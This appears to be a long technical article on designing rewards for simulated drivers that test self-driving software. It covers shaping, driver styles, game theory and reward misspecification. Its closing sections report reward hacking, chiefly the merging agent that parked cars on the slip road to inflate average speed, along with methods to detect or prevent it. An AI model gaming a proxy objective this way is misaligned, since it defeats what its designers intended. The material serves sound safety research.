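Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the merge point in metres, and the driver starts 100 metres away with a discount factor of 0.99. If the driver stays parked, it receives a shaping reward of −99 + 100 = 1 at every step, which gives a discounted total of 100 over an endless wait. If it drives to the merge point, the discounted total is also exactly 100, only received sooner, so shaping doesn't favour staying parked. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common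 statement that going round in a loop earns no shaping reward. Individual steps can earn some, but the total gives no policy an advantage.

The guarantee holds only if the potential depends on the state and not on the action, and the formula uses the agent's own discount factor. In drives that never end, the discount factor must also be below 1 and the potential must stay within fixed bounds, so that the last term shrinks to zero. In drives that end, the usual solution is to set the potential to zero at every real ending, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Suppose the potential is ten times the fraction of the route completed, and a crash leaves it unchanged. Ignoring discounting, a driver that crashes nine-tenths of the way keeps 9 points that a parked driver never gets. Setting the potential to zero subtracts those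 points at the moment of the crash. It also subtracts the 10 points at arrival, so any reward for arriving has to be part of the original reward.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) drops this condition to get a stronger effect on learning speed, but loses the guarantee. Other extensions, such as potentials that change over time, keep the guarantee. But *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that one method for converting any reward into potential form can change the best policy.

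Potential-based shaping can't repair a bad reward, because if crashing into the lorry is the best policy before shaping, it is still the best policy afterwards. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with different estimates of its returns. Shaping can help the agent find a good policy sooner, so if training stops early, the simulated driver may behave differently than it would have without shaping.

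### The other meaning of "reward shaping"

Researchers also use "reward shaping" to mean adding terms or adjusting weights until the agent behaves as they want. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of walking robots, uses "direct reward shaping" to mean giving the agent the value of $\Phi$ as a reward at every step, instead of the change in $\Phi$. Those rewards do not cancel out, so they can change which policy is best. Adjusting weights can do the same, as when a heavier weight on speed gave the impatient moment a higher reward than the cautious one.

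A designer who wants to simulate a particular kind of driver may want to change the best policy. A preference for short gaps or gentle braking therefore has to be part of the original reward. If the designer used the gap score only as a potential, the agent would gain reward as the gap opened and lose it as the gap closed or the drive ended. With enough training, it would keep no more distance than it would without the gap score.

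## Giving simulated drivers different styles

A vehicle under test should meet impatient, cautious and ordinary drivers, sometimes all in one scene, and each needs a slightly different reward. *SavviDriver* (Chan, Zilberman and Cheng, 2026) presents a framework for testing self-driving vehicles in varied traffic, where the vehicles share functional goals but differ in non-functional ones. On the slip road, every driver would have to reach the motorway lane without a collision, but one might care most about speed and another about a long gap.

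This division keeps the simulated drivers plausible, because even the most impatient one gains nothing by ramming another car. It also limits how much they can differ. Some people accept a higher risk of crashing than others, but a designer cannot express that difference directly if avoiding collisions is a shared functional goal. Other researchers either keep the collision penalty far above everything else for every driver or make it one of the settings that define a style.

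### Drivers as players in a game

In 2024, the same group and two other colleagues presented SafeDriveRL, which combines reinforcement learning with non-cooperative game theory. Developers often train self-driving software with simulated road users who follow fixed rules, such as traffic laws, so the software may not cope when a human driver suddenly changes lanes. SafeDriveRL uses rewards based on human behaviour to produce such surprises and assess how the vehicle handles them. Developers can then use the data to make the vehicle more robust.

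In a non-cooperative game, each player pursues its own payoff and the players cannot make binding agreements, though they need not be hostile to one another. Merging onto a motorway is a simple example. Each cell in the table below gives illustrative payoffs, first for the merging driver and then for the driver already on the motorway.

| | Motorway driver keeps speed | Motorway driver slows down |
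|---|---|---|
| Merging driver enters | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| Merging driver waits | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two outcomes are stable: the merging driver enters and the other slows down, or the merging driver waits and the other keeps its speed. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither driver can do better by changing only its own choice. Both remain stable if the designer reduces the merging driver's crash penalty from 10 to 1, so the rewards alone don't determine who gives way.

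The penalty determines how confident the merging driver must be that the other driver will slow down. With a penalty of 10, entering is worthwhile only if the probability is above 91 per cent, while with a penalty of 1 it need only be above 50 per cent. A driver's style thus depends on both its utility function and what it expects other drivers to do.

### Drivers who expect different things of others

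Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, built simulated drivers who differ in their expectations. The drivers travel on a three-lane motorway at 62 to 98 km/h, and all the trained ones learn from the same reward:

$$R=w_1c+w_2v+w_3h+w_4e$$

| Term | Weight | Value at each step |
|---|---|---|
| $c$, safe distance | 10,000 | −1 if another car violates the safe zone of 6 by 2 metres around the driver's car, otherwise 0 |
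| $v$, speed | 5 | Speed minus 80 km/h, in m/s, divided by 2.5 |
| $h$, headway | 1 | −1 if the car ahead is within 21 metres, 0 up to 42 metres, 1 beyond that |
| $e$, effort | 1 | 0 for carrying on unchanged, −5 for hard braking or acceleration, −1 for any other action |

With these weights, an extra 1 m/s of speed adds 2 points per step, as much as the full difference between having a close car ahead and a distant one. The drivers therefore have good reason to close up if it lets them go slightly faster. But the penalty for entering another car's safe zone equals the speed reward for 1,000 steps at top speed.

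At each step a driver chooses one of seven actions: keep the same speed and lane, accelerate, brake, accelerate hard, brake hard, change lane to the left, or change lane to the right. Ordinary acceleration and braking are at 2.5 m/s², and hard acceleration and braking are at 5 m/s². The simulator blocks a lane change if a car in the target lane is alongside, or is close and approaching. Li, Oyler and colleagues found that blocking these moves removed bad behaviour more effectively than penalising it, and made learning faster.

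The drivers' expectations come from level-k reasoning, an idea from game theory. A level-0 driver follows a fixed rule without considering how others will respond. Here it brakes if the car ahead is too close or approaching, and never changes lanes. A level-1 driver learns its policy in traffic where all the other drivers are level-0, so it learns to expect their behavior. A level-2 driver learns among level-1 drivers. The simulation stops at level 2 because people rarely show level-3 reasoning in experiments.

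In one scene, the lane ahead is clear and a level-1 driver would accelerate, but a level-2 driver keeps its speed because a car in the next lane might move across. More reasoning did not make driving safer overall. Level-2 drivers among level-1 traffic had more safe-zone violations than level-1 drivers among level-0 traffic. The researchers suggest this is because level-1 traffic is harder to predict.

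They then used the drivers to test two self-driving programs. Neither program had a violation when all the other drivers were level-0. When 10 per cent were level-0, 60 per cent level-1 and 30 per cent level-2, both had many, often because the self-driving car and another car moved into the same lane at the same time. In traffic of 20 cars, the better program had a violation in 31.8 per cent of its 200-second runs, and tuning it for safety reduced this only to 27.5 per cent.

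The mixture came from an experiment in which people played coordination games, not from observations of driving. Only later work compared level-k drivers statistically with traffic data. Every trained driver has the same weights, so the mixture doesn't include different preferences. Li, Oyler and colleagues suggest that the weights could vary with aggressiveness and that the penalties for effort could be tuned to different people. *Game Theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network* gives its vehicles different driving styles and uses them to test and tune self-driving programs at junctions without traffic lights.

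### Training one policy on many rewards

A designer could train a separate policy for each set of weights. Reward conditioning instead trains a single policy on many sets. At the start of each training drive, the software draws a setting $c$ at random, which contains the weights and sometimes other numbers that define the reward. It calculates the agent's rewards from that setting and also gives the setting to the policy as an input. The policy then learns to maximise the return averaged over all the settings:

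$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p(c)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi(\cdot\mid s,c)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1};c)\right]$$

Here $p(c)$ is the distribution from which the software draws the settings. After training, the tester chooses a value of $c$, and the same network drives in the corresponding style.

The policy has to receive $c$ as an input. If the weights of a linear sum varied but were not inputs to the policy, the best policy would be the one for the average weights, and every simulated driver would behave the same way.

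For the merging driver, $c$ could contain the weights for speed, gap and smoothness. In the earlier example, the impatient moment scores higher than the cautious one once speed has enough weight, so a conditioned policy would be trained on settings that favour each of them. Normalising the weights, as GO4RES does, also avoids training on settings that differ only in scale. If the whole reward is a weighted sum, such settings describe the same driver, because doubling every weight doubles the return of every policy.

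The setting can also include the thresholds of the utility functions, so that one policy can learn to keep a headway of at least 0.8 seconds with one setting and at least 1.5 seconds with another.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025) combined reward conditioning with self-play on a very large scale. In self-play, copies of the learning agent are one another's traffic. Their simulator, Gigaflow, can produce 42 years of driving experience per hour on one computer with eight graphics processors. The policy learned from 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, without any human driving data. Training took ten days, or about 10,000 years of driving at that rate. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation.

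When a conditioned policy trains by self-play, each car draws its own setting, so the policy learns several styles and also learns to drive among them. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, use a smaller system modelled on Gigaflow and draw the weight of each driver's collision penalty from between 0 and 1, so some drivers avoid collisions above all else and others largely ignore them. But these drivers learn from one another rather than from people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce "alien driving conventions" that are incompatible with human drivers.

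### What "aggressive", "normal" and "cautious" mean in numbers

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, used the Gigaflow approach to build traffic for BehaviorBench, a benchmark for self-driving software. Their policy takes a setting of ten numbers. Three named styles are fixed points within the range it was trained on, and these are the settings that most clearly distinguish them:

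| Setting | Training range | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit (m/s) | 5 to 50 | 45 | 20 | 10 |
| Smallest acceptable time to collision (s) | 0 to 10 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Collision penalty, before adding 0.1 per m/s of speed | 0 to 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Penalty for harsh acceleration or jerk | 0 to 0.033 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.033 |

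The first two settings are thresholds for speed and time to collision. A driver loses 0.1 reward at each step when it exceeds its speed limit, and another 0.1 at each step when its time to collision with the car ahead is too short. At ten steps a second, one second of either violation cancels the reward for reaching the destination. If a driver is closing on the car ahead at 5 m/s, the time-to-collision penalty begins at 40 metres for the cautious style, 15 metres for the normal one and 5 metres for the aggressive one.

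The tenfold difference between the collision penalties in the table applies only to a collision at a standstill. At 20 m/s, the part that depends on speed adds 2 to each, making the penalty 2.3 for the aggressive driver and 5 for the normal driver. Even for the aggressive driver, the penalty for crashing at 20 m/s is larger than the reward for arriving.

Distelzweig and colleagues checked the settings by changing one number of the normal driver at a time, in traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model:

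| Change to the normal driver | Main effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit from 20 to 10 m/s | Mean speed falls from 9.0 to 6.7 m/s | Comfort violations per drive rise from 0.6 to 4.8 |
| Collision penalty from 3 to 0.3 | At-fault collisions rise from 3.7% to 4.9% of drives | Small |
| Comfort penalty removed | Comfort violations per drive rise from 0.6 to 5.1 | Mean speed rises to 9.8 m/s |
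| Time-to-collision penalty removed | At-fault collisions rise to 4.8% of drives | Mean speed rises to 9.7 m/s |
| Reward for lane alignment cut by 98% | No clear effect | Small |

Most of the settings work as their names suggest, but the size of a change in a weight doesn't reliably predict its effect. Cutting the collision penalty by 90 per cent raised collisions by only about a third, and cutting the alignment reward by even more made no difference, probably because other parts of the reward already keep the car aligned with its lane.

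The settings within a style also interact. The cautious driver has the largest penalty for harsh movements, but it makes markedly more of them than the normal driver because its low speed limit and long time to collision force it to keep slowing down and adjusting its distance. A tester who wanted a driver that was both cautious and smooth would have to relax one of these thresholds.

Cautious traffic was also the hardest for the vehicle under test. In the benchmark's difficult scenes, a rule-based planner scored 20.8 out of 100 among aggressive drivers, 14.0 among normal ones and 8.4 among cautious ones. Its at-fault collision rate was 3.4 per cent in aggressive traffic and 6.9 per cent in cautious traffic. The benchmark counts hitting a stationary car as the moving vehicle's fault. Distelzweig and colleagues explain that drivers who keep yielding block the road for a planner that cannot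 negotiate. In one scene, a cautious driver waited at the entrance to an intersection for the entire simulation, and in another it reversed to make room for an aggressive driver.

*Apollo World* found the opposite, with far more collisions among aggressive drivers than among conservative ones. The two systems use different traffic models, scenes and vehicles under test, so the results don't contradict each other, but developers cannot assume that aggressive traffic is always the stricter test.

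### How further training can blur a style

*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the named styles to improve a driving policy. It starts with a conditioned policy trained for 100 billion steps with the BehaviorBench method. Under the normal setting, this policy most often fails by waiting until time runs out, which happens in 23 per cent of the difficult drives. More practice in the same style mostly repeats the mistake, so *CounterPlay* returns to an earlier moment in the drive and tries again in another style.

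The program returns to the last stored moment at which the policy's own estimate of its future return was at least halfway between its highest value and its value at the failure. If those values were 0.8 and 0.2, the threshold would be 0.5. From there, the policy drives once with its original setting and once in each of five styles: cautious, normal, aggressive and the two midpoints between them. The other cars keep their own settings but react to what happens.

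CounterPlay keeps a retry only if the driver reaches its goal safely and no other vehicle has a new crash or road departure, or has one earlier than in the original drive. It then repeats the successful retry with new random choices to check that the success was not luck, and trains the policy to behave the same way under the normal setting. This extra training took only 1 billion steps and fixed 46 per cent of the timeouts, compared with 5 per cent for ordinary self-play of the same length.

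The results also show how the style setting worked before and after this training, in the same difficult scenes:

| Setting | Score before | At-fault collisions before | Score after | At-fault collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.5 | 3.8% | 66.6 | 2.6% |
| Halfway | 64.2 | 4.0% | 73.6 | 1.8% |
| Aggressive | 69.9 | 4.4% | 73.6 | 1.9% |

Before the extra training, more aggressive drivers reached their goals more often and caused more collisions, and the halfway setting was almost exactly in the middle on both measures. After the extra training, the halfway and aggressive settings gave nearly identical results, and neither caused more collisions than the normal setting.

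CounterPlay trains the normal setting to copy what worked in other styles. This is an improvement for self-driving software, since the policy becomes both safer and more successful, but it would be a problem for a simulated driver because "normal" no longer describes the same driver. A tester who improves a conditioned policy this way would have to measure all its styles again before comparing new test results with old ones.

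Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that the search can find only solutions that one of the five hand-chosen styles can produce. Searching with all five styles still scored better (66.6) than searching with only the cautious style (57.0) or only the aggressive style (65.8).

### Racing styles a designer can adjust

Driving games also need cars that behave in different ways, but their designers are free to choose styles that no ordinary driver has. Researchers at Sony, Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, trained a conditioned agent for the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Its reward keeps the main task separate from the style:

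$$r(s,a;\theta)=r_{\text{task}}(s,a)+\sum_i\theta_i\,r_{\text{style }i}(s,a)$$

The task reward stays the same, while the style weights $\theta_i$ vary from one training race to the next. SavviDriver similarly separates shared functional goals from non-functional goals that vary. If all the style weights are zero, the agent races as well as it can.

The Gran Turismo agent has five styles: overtaking, defending, saving tyres, saving fuel and aggressiveness. The first four use weights. Aggressiveness uses two thresholds that set the size of a zone around each opponent where the agent loses reward. An agent with a smaller zone can drive closer to opponents without a penalty.

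Capobianco and colleagues measured the tyre and fuel styles on one circuit, with tyre wear and fuel use sped up. At the strongest settings, the agent could delay its pit stop by up to 60 per cent but lost two to three seconds a lap. A designer or player can choose any intermediate setting during the race. The tyre style is easy to verify because the game can directly measure how long the tyres last, whereas there is no such obvious measure of whether an agent drives like an impatient commuter.

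Negative weights can produce behaviour that the designer did not directly specify. When the researchers reversed the sign of the tyre-saving weight, the agent earned reward for wearing out its tyres and began to drift, sliding the car sideways through corners. This might make a game opponent more entertaining, but in a traffic simulation, reversing one measure of careful driving may not produce a realistic careless driver.

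The same paper trains an agent with 18 styles, such as preferring a certain weapon, for Horizon Forbidden West, an adventure game in which the player fights machines. To train these styles efficiently, the researchers reuse each recorded step by calculating what its reward would have been under four other style settings. This works because a style changes the reward but not what happens in the game after a given action. Without this reuse, both the agent's win rate and its adherence to the requested style dropped significantly. The same method should work for a simulated car, because its response to the brakes doesn't depend on how much its driver values comfort.

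### One policy or several

If the tester needs more than a few styles, training one conditioned policy usually takes less computing time than training a separate policy for each. Distelzweig and colleagues trained an ordinary policy and a conditioned one with only 4 per cent more parameters. Each took about 20 hours to train for 100 billion steps on eight graphics processors. At that rate, training the three named styles separately would take about 60 hours, and every new style would add another 20. A conditioned policy can produce a new style without further training if the setting is within its training range.

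The saving from using one policy instead of several specialists would be less attractive if that policy drove much worse. Capobianco and colleagues compared the two approaches in Horizon Forbidden West, training a specialist for each of five styles. The style score measures how fully the agent followed the requested style.

| Style | Style score, one policy | Style score, specialist | Win rate, one policy | Win rate, specialist |
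|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close combat | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| One particular weapon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Electric shocks | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

The specialists were slightly better at the first three styles. They won far fewer fights with the last two, although the shock specialist followed its style more closely. The researchers suggest that practising other styles can help an agent explore and learn useful skills. Driving may be different because a merging car has fewer ways to succeed than a character with six weapons and traps.

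A conditioned policy covers a continuous range of styles, but it gets less training on some than on others. In BehaviorBench, the software draws each setting independently and uniformly from its range. Only about one training drive in 900 has a speed limit of at least 45 m/s and penalties of at most 0.3 for both collisions and leaving the road, as the aggressive style does. Training for 100 billion steps still includes about 110 million steps of such drives, or four months of driving. With fewer training steps or more settings, the policy could be least well trained on the extreme styles that testers often want most.

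Designers can change how they draw the settings, but Distelzweig and colleagues point out that this only moves the work from designing a reward to designing a distribution of rewards. The best way to draw them also depends on the styles. Capobianco and colleagues drew the five racing styles independently, but doing the same with the 18 combat styles significantly reduced performance because many of them conflict. They mostly trained the combat styles one at a time, each with a randomly chosen strength.

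Separate policies are easier to inspect and keep fixed than one network shared by all styles. The level-1 and level-2 drivers of Li, Oyler and colleagues each choose among seven actions in 177,147 possible observations, so a tester can look up how likely a given driver is to brake in a given situation. A tester can't look this up in a network with 637,000 parameters. Testers can vary one setting at a time, as BehaviorBench does, but three values for each of ten settings make 59,049 combinations. A tester can also replace one separate policy without changing the others, while retraining a shared network can alter every style at once.

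A few separate policies, or a conditioned policy that is never retrained, seem safer for a test that has to give comparable results for years. Conditioning is more useful for filling a simulation with varied traffic, or for finding the kinds of driver that a vehicle handles badly. It also allows a driver's style to change during a drive. The combat agent took an average of 3.5 steps, or 0.7 seconds, to switch weapons after a request. A simulated driver could similarly become less patient after a long wait on the slip road.

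### What weights cannot express

Lowering the collision penalty cannot make a driver inattentive, and an inattentive driver tests the other vehicle differently from an impatient one. An impatient driver follows too closely for some time, so the vehicle under test may detect the short headway and prepare, whereas an inattentive driver may keep an ordinary distance until it fails to brake.

The conditioned drivers in BehaviorBench receive the exact positions and speeds of the 31 nearest road users ten times a second, whatever their style. The aggressive driver is therefore a person with unusual preferences and perfect awareness. A designer can limit that awareness by delaying the observations. If the policy receives the state from $k$ steps ago, its observation is

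$$o_t=g(s_{t-k})$$

where $g$ selects what the driver can see. Suppose the impatient driver from the earlier example follows 21.6 metres behind another car, with both travelling at 27 m/s, and the car ahead brakes to a stop. If the follower brakes equally hard after a delay, the gap shrinks by 27 metres for every second of delay. A driver who reacts within 0.1 seconds stops with 18.9 metres to spare. One who reacts after 0.8 seconds just touches the other car, and one who looked away for 1.5 seconds hits it.

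But adding the delay during training may not produce this crash. An agent that always sees the road 1.5 seconds late can learn to keep a longer gap, which makes it a careful driver with slow reactions. Distracted people are dangerous partly because they don't allow for their distraction. A designer can imitate this by training the policy without the delay and adding it only during the test. The designer can also make lapses rare and unpredictable in training, though an agent with a large collision penalty may still leave some extra room for them.

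A driver can also see a car in time but misjudge it. In Li, Oyler and colleagues' motorway model, drivers observe distances only as "close", "nominal" or "far", and relative movement only as "approaching", "stable" or "moving away". They cannot tell whether the gap to a car 40 metres ahead is closing at 1 m/s or 10 m/s, although the time to collision is 40 seconds in one case and 4 in the other. They also cannot see a car hidden behind another. All the drivers in the model share these limits, but a tester could give some drivers coarser categories or a shorter range of vision than others.

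Errors in carrying out a decision should be modeled by altering the policy's chosen action before the simulator applies it, for example by making the car brake less than the driver intended. Sisask and colleagues multiply every steering and acceleration command by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1, although they do this to prepare the policy for different cars rather than to imitate clumsy drivers.

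Such errors have to last long enough to matter. A person who misjudges a gap usually acts on the same misjudgement for several seconds. If the simulator instead adds an independent random error to the acceleration ten times a second, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², the errors largely cancel out, and their average over a second has a standard deviation of only about 0.3 m/s². The simulated driver then jitters but ends up roughly where it would have without the errors.

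A trained policy approaches the best possible behaviour for its reward. But Sarkar, in work at the University of Waterloo on game-theoretic models of traffic, notes that people in real traffic rarely choose the action that such a model calculates to be optimal. Changing the reward's weights changes which behaviour is optimal, but the agent still learns to follow it as consistently as its training allows. A designer who wants a simulated driver to hesitate, change its mind or miss a usable gap has to add those behaviours separately.

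## How a reward can misstate the driver that was intended

A simulated driver may crash because the tester intended it to be reckless, because the reward favoured different driving from what the tester intended, or because the agent failed to learn what the reward favoured. The tester cannot tell which from the crash alone. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the behaviour a reward favours and the behaviour its designer intended. Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Knox and colleagues consider the term "reward hacking" unfair because it implies that the agent is at fault when it has correctly optimised a flawed reward.

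### Four ways to get the wrong driver

The designer may leave a goal out of the reward. In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) trained a highway driver with a reward that didn't penalise lane changes, so it could weave through traffic without losing reward. To correct such omissions, their method lets a user mark stretches of bad driving and trains a neural network to penalise similar ones. In the highway test, a simulated user objected to more than two lane changes in five steps.

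The reward may include the right goal but measure it badly. The merging driver was supposed to match the motorway's speed, but its utility function compared its speed with a fixed 30 m/s, which encouraged it to drive faster than a slow queue.

A reward may have the right goals and measurements but the wrong weights. A driver meant to be slightly impatient becomes a tailgater if the penalty for a short gap is too small, and the driver on the blocked road crashes because the penalty for waiting is too large. The rule for combining scores can cause the same kind of error, as the misplaced minimum did in the parking rover's reward.

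Finally, training can fail even when the reward is right. Sisask and colleagues found that their simulated driver sometimes stopped partway through a tight turn although it had room to finish. They suspect that it had not encountered such turns on its training map. If the designer changed the reward to fix this, the reward might no longer describe the driver correctly.

Knox and colleagues recommend a comparison that helps separate the last cause from the other three. The designer takes the bad drive, changes it just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and calculates the return of both versions. If the bad drive has the higher return, the reward is at fault. If the corrected drive does, the reward favoured the better driving but the agent did not learn it.

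In the tight turn, Sisask and colleagues' reward gives 0.25 for reaching the next waypoint. A perfectly placed stationary car earns less than 0.0003 per step, so it would need more than 90 seconds to earn as much. Stopping makes sense under this reward only if the car is likely to hit the edge of the road, and it had enough room to avoid that. This suggests that the car stopped because of its training rather than the reward.

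### Eight checks on a reward

Knox and colleagues devised eight checks for rewards and applied them to 19 publications on self-driving. They examined ten of these in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing information. Failing any of the first five checks means the reward is flawed, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

| Check | Sign of a problem | Result for published rewards |
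|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving rather than an outcome, without any guarantee that the best policy stays the same | At least 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 examined in detail discussed a guarantee |
| Preference orderings | The reward ranks two drives differently from how people would | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference points | The reward permits more risk than people accept | All 9 permitted far too much |
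| Learnable loopholes | The agent develops a bad habit that increases its return | No catastrophic cases, but a racing agent always kept to the centre of the track |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome that matters | All 10 lacked at least one |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | No count given |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusted the reward until the agent behaved well | All 8 whose researchers described their process |
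| Incomplete description | The publication omits the full reward, discount factor, step length or conditions for ending a drive | 9 of 10 |

The check for unsafe shaping follows textbook advice to reward outcomes instead of the designer's idea of how to achieve them. For example, one published reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a driver from moving away from an erratic car. But a simulated driver's habits may be what the tester wants to reproduce, so the check should apply only to terms the designer added to speed up learning.

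The preference check used for self-driving vehicles, in which people judge which of two drives is better, also needs adapting for simulated drivers. People should instead judge which drive is more like the intended person's. If that person is an impatient driver, the closer match may be the worse drive.

### How much risk a reward permits

To check how rewards rank outcomes, Knox and colleagues compared crashing halfway to the destination with never leaving the parking space. An early reward for the CARLA simulator gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, crashing halfway earns about 501 points and staying parked earns none.

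A reward can pass this check and still permit a lot of risk. The indifference check adds a successful drive and asks how likely a crash must be before setting off is no better than staying put. If $q$ is the probability of a crash and $G$ is the return of each outcome, the two choices are equally good when

$$G_{\text{stay}}=(1-q)\,G_{\text{success}}+q\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

which gives

$$q=\frac{G_{\text{success}}-G_{\text{stay}}}{G_{\text{success}}-G_{\text{crash}}}$$

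Knox and colleagues apply this to the intersection reward described earlier, which subtracts 0.01 every 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. They assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, that a crash happens halfway, and that a car that never sets off waits until the 20-second limit.

| Outcome | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
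| Crash | 10 | −10 − 0.1 = −10.1 |
| Staying put | 100 | −1 |

The crash probability at the indifference point is therefore

$$q=\frac{0.8-(-1)}{0.8-(-10.1)}=\frac{1.8}{10.9}\approx 0.165$$

Under this reward, an agent that crashes on 16 per cent of its crossings has a higher expected return than one that never crosses. The two returns are equal when there are about five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so at that rate the agent crashes once every 110 metres.

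The result also depends on details that seem unrelated to safety. If the time limit is 60 seconds, the total penalty for staying put is 3 and the permitted crash probability rises to 35 per cent. Knox and colleagues leave out discounting, and a discount factor of 0.99 per step would reduce the original figure to about 13 per cent. With the original time limit and no discounting, permitting only one crash in 1,000 crossings would require a collision penalty of about 1,800 instead of 10.

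Only one other reward passed the preference check. Under it, a driver can crash on about 4 per cent of drives, or roughly once per kilometre, and still count as acceptable. Even by this standard, an acceptable driver could crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

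A realistic penalty could teach an unskilled agent never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a competent policy, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value as the agent improves.

The indifference point does not predict a trained agent's crash rate, which may be much lower if the agent loses little reward by driving safely. But calculating it helps a designer who wants a reckless driver check whether the reward describes someone who takes chances at junctions or someone who would accept a crash on every sixth crossing.

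### The car that refused to merge

A well-known example of reward hacking comes from a simulated motorway merge. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on a proxy reward and judged them by the true reward, which represented what the designer wanted. The agent controlled the acceleration of cars joining a motorway from a slip road, while the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model. The true reward favoured short average journey times and gentle acceleration. The proxy replaced journey time with the average speed of all the cars.

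Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. The cars on the motorway greatly outnumbered the merging ones and no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose. The average journey time also rose, because the cars on the slip road stayed there.

Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and one is on the slip road. If the car on the slip road merges, all 20 travel at 23 m/s. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 25 m/s and the average over all 20 is 23.75 m/s. The proxy reward, average speed, is therefore higher when the car stops.

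The change in behaviour was abrupt. Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition and warn that extrapolating from smaller agents would not predict it. They tried four proxies in traffic:

| Proxy | Kind of error | Did the true reward fall in more capable agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for acceleration too small | Weights | No |
| Penalty for lane changes too small | Weights | Yes, abruptly |
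| Average speed instead of journey time | Measurement | Yes, abruptly |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Measurement of only part of the road | Yes, abruptly |

They also tested five proxies outside traffic, in simulations of a pandemic, diabetes treatment and an Atari game. Five of all nine proxies led to a lower true reward, four of them abruptly. Other measures of capability mattered besides network size. In traffic, giving the agent finer control of its acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same.

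Average speed, the proxy in the merging example, was the only one that Pan and colleagues found to be negatively correlated with the true reward. A designer could therefore have discovered the problem by scoring some sample drives with both rewards. In most of the other cases, the agent hacked the proxy even though it was positively correlated with the true reward.

The agent was also managing traffic rather than imitating a person. A driver rewarded for its own speed gains nothing by parking on the slip road. A simulated driver could have the same problem if its goal model includes a goal about traffic as a whole, such as not holding other people up.

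Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller policy. For the agents rewarded for average speed, three detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 53 to 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Preparing for every plausible reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) returned to the merging environment with a method that doesn't require the designer to know the true reward. It assumes only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ on a reference policy's drives. In the merging test, the reference policy was a neural network trained to copy the Intelligent Driver Model.

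The correlation says nothing about situations that the reference policy never encounters, and an agent can exploit the proxy there. An earlier method called ORPO therefore maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy's behaviour. Liu and colleagues instead consider every reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. After rescaling the rewards, the agent has to maximise

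$$r\,\bar R-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\bar R^{\,2}}$$

$\bar R$ is the agent's average proxy reward, on a scale where the reference policy averages 0. $\chi^2$ measures how much the agent and the reference policy differ in the situations they enter and the actions they take there. If $r$ is 1, the second term disappears and the agent can simply maximize the proxy reward. If $r$ is 0.3, the second term has about three times the weight of the first, so the agent should depart from the reference policy only for a large gain in proxy reward.

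A second version, the linear method, considers only weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. In the merging test, these features were speed, acceleration and headway. This resembles the situation of a designer who has chosen the right goals but is unsure how to weight them.

| Policy | True reward | Worst case, any correlated reward | Worst case, weighted sums of the known features |
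|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −1,004 | 0 | 0 |
| ORPO | −666 | −19,600 | −0.69 |
| Max-min method | −750 | −268 | −0.06 |
| Linear max-min method | −675 | −11,900 | 0.20 |

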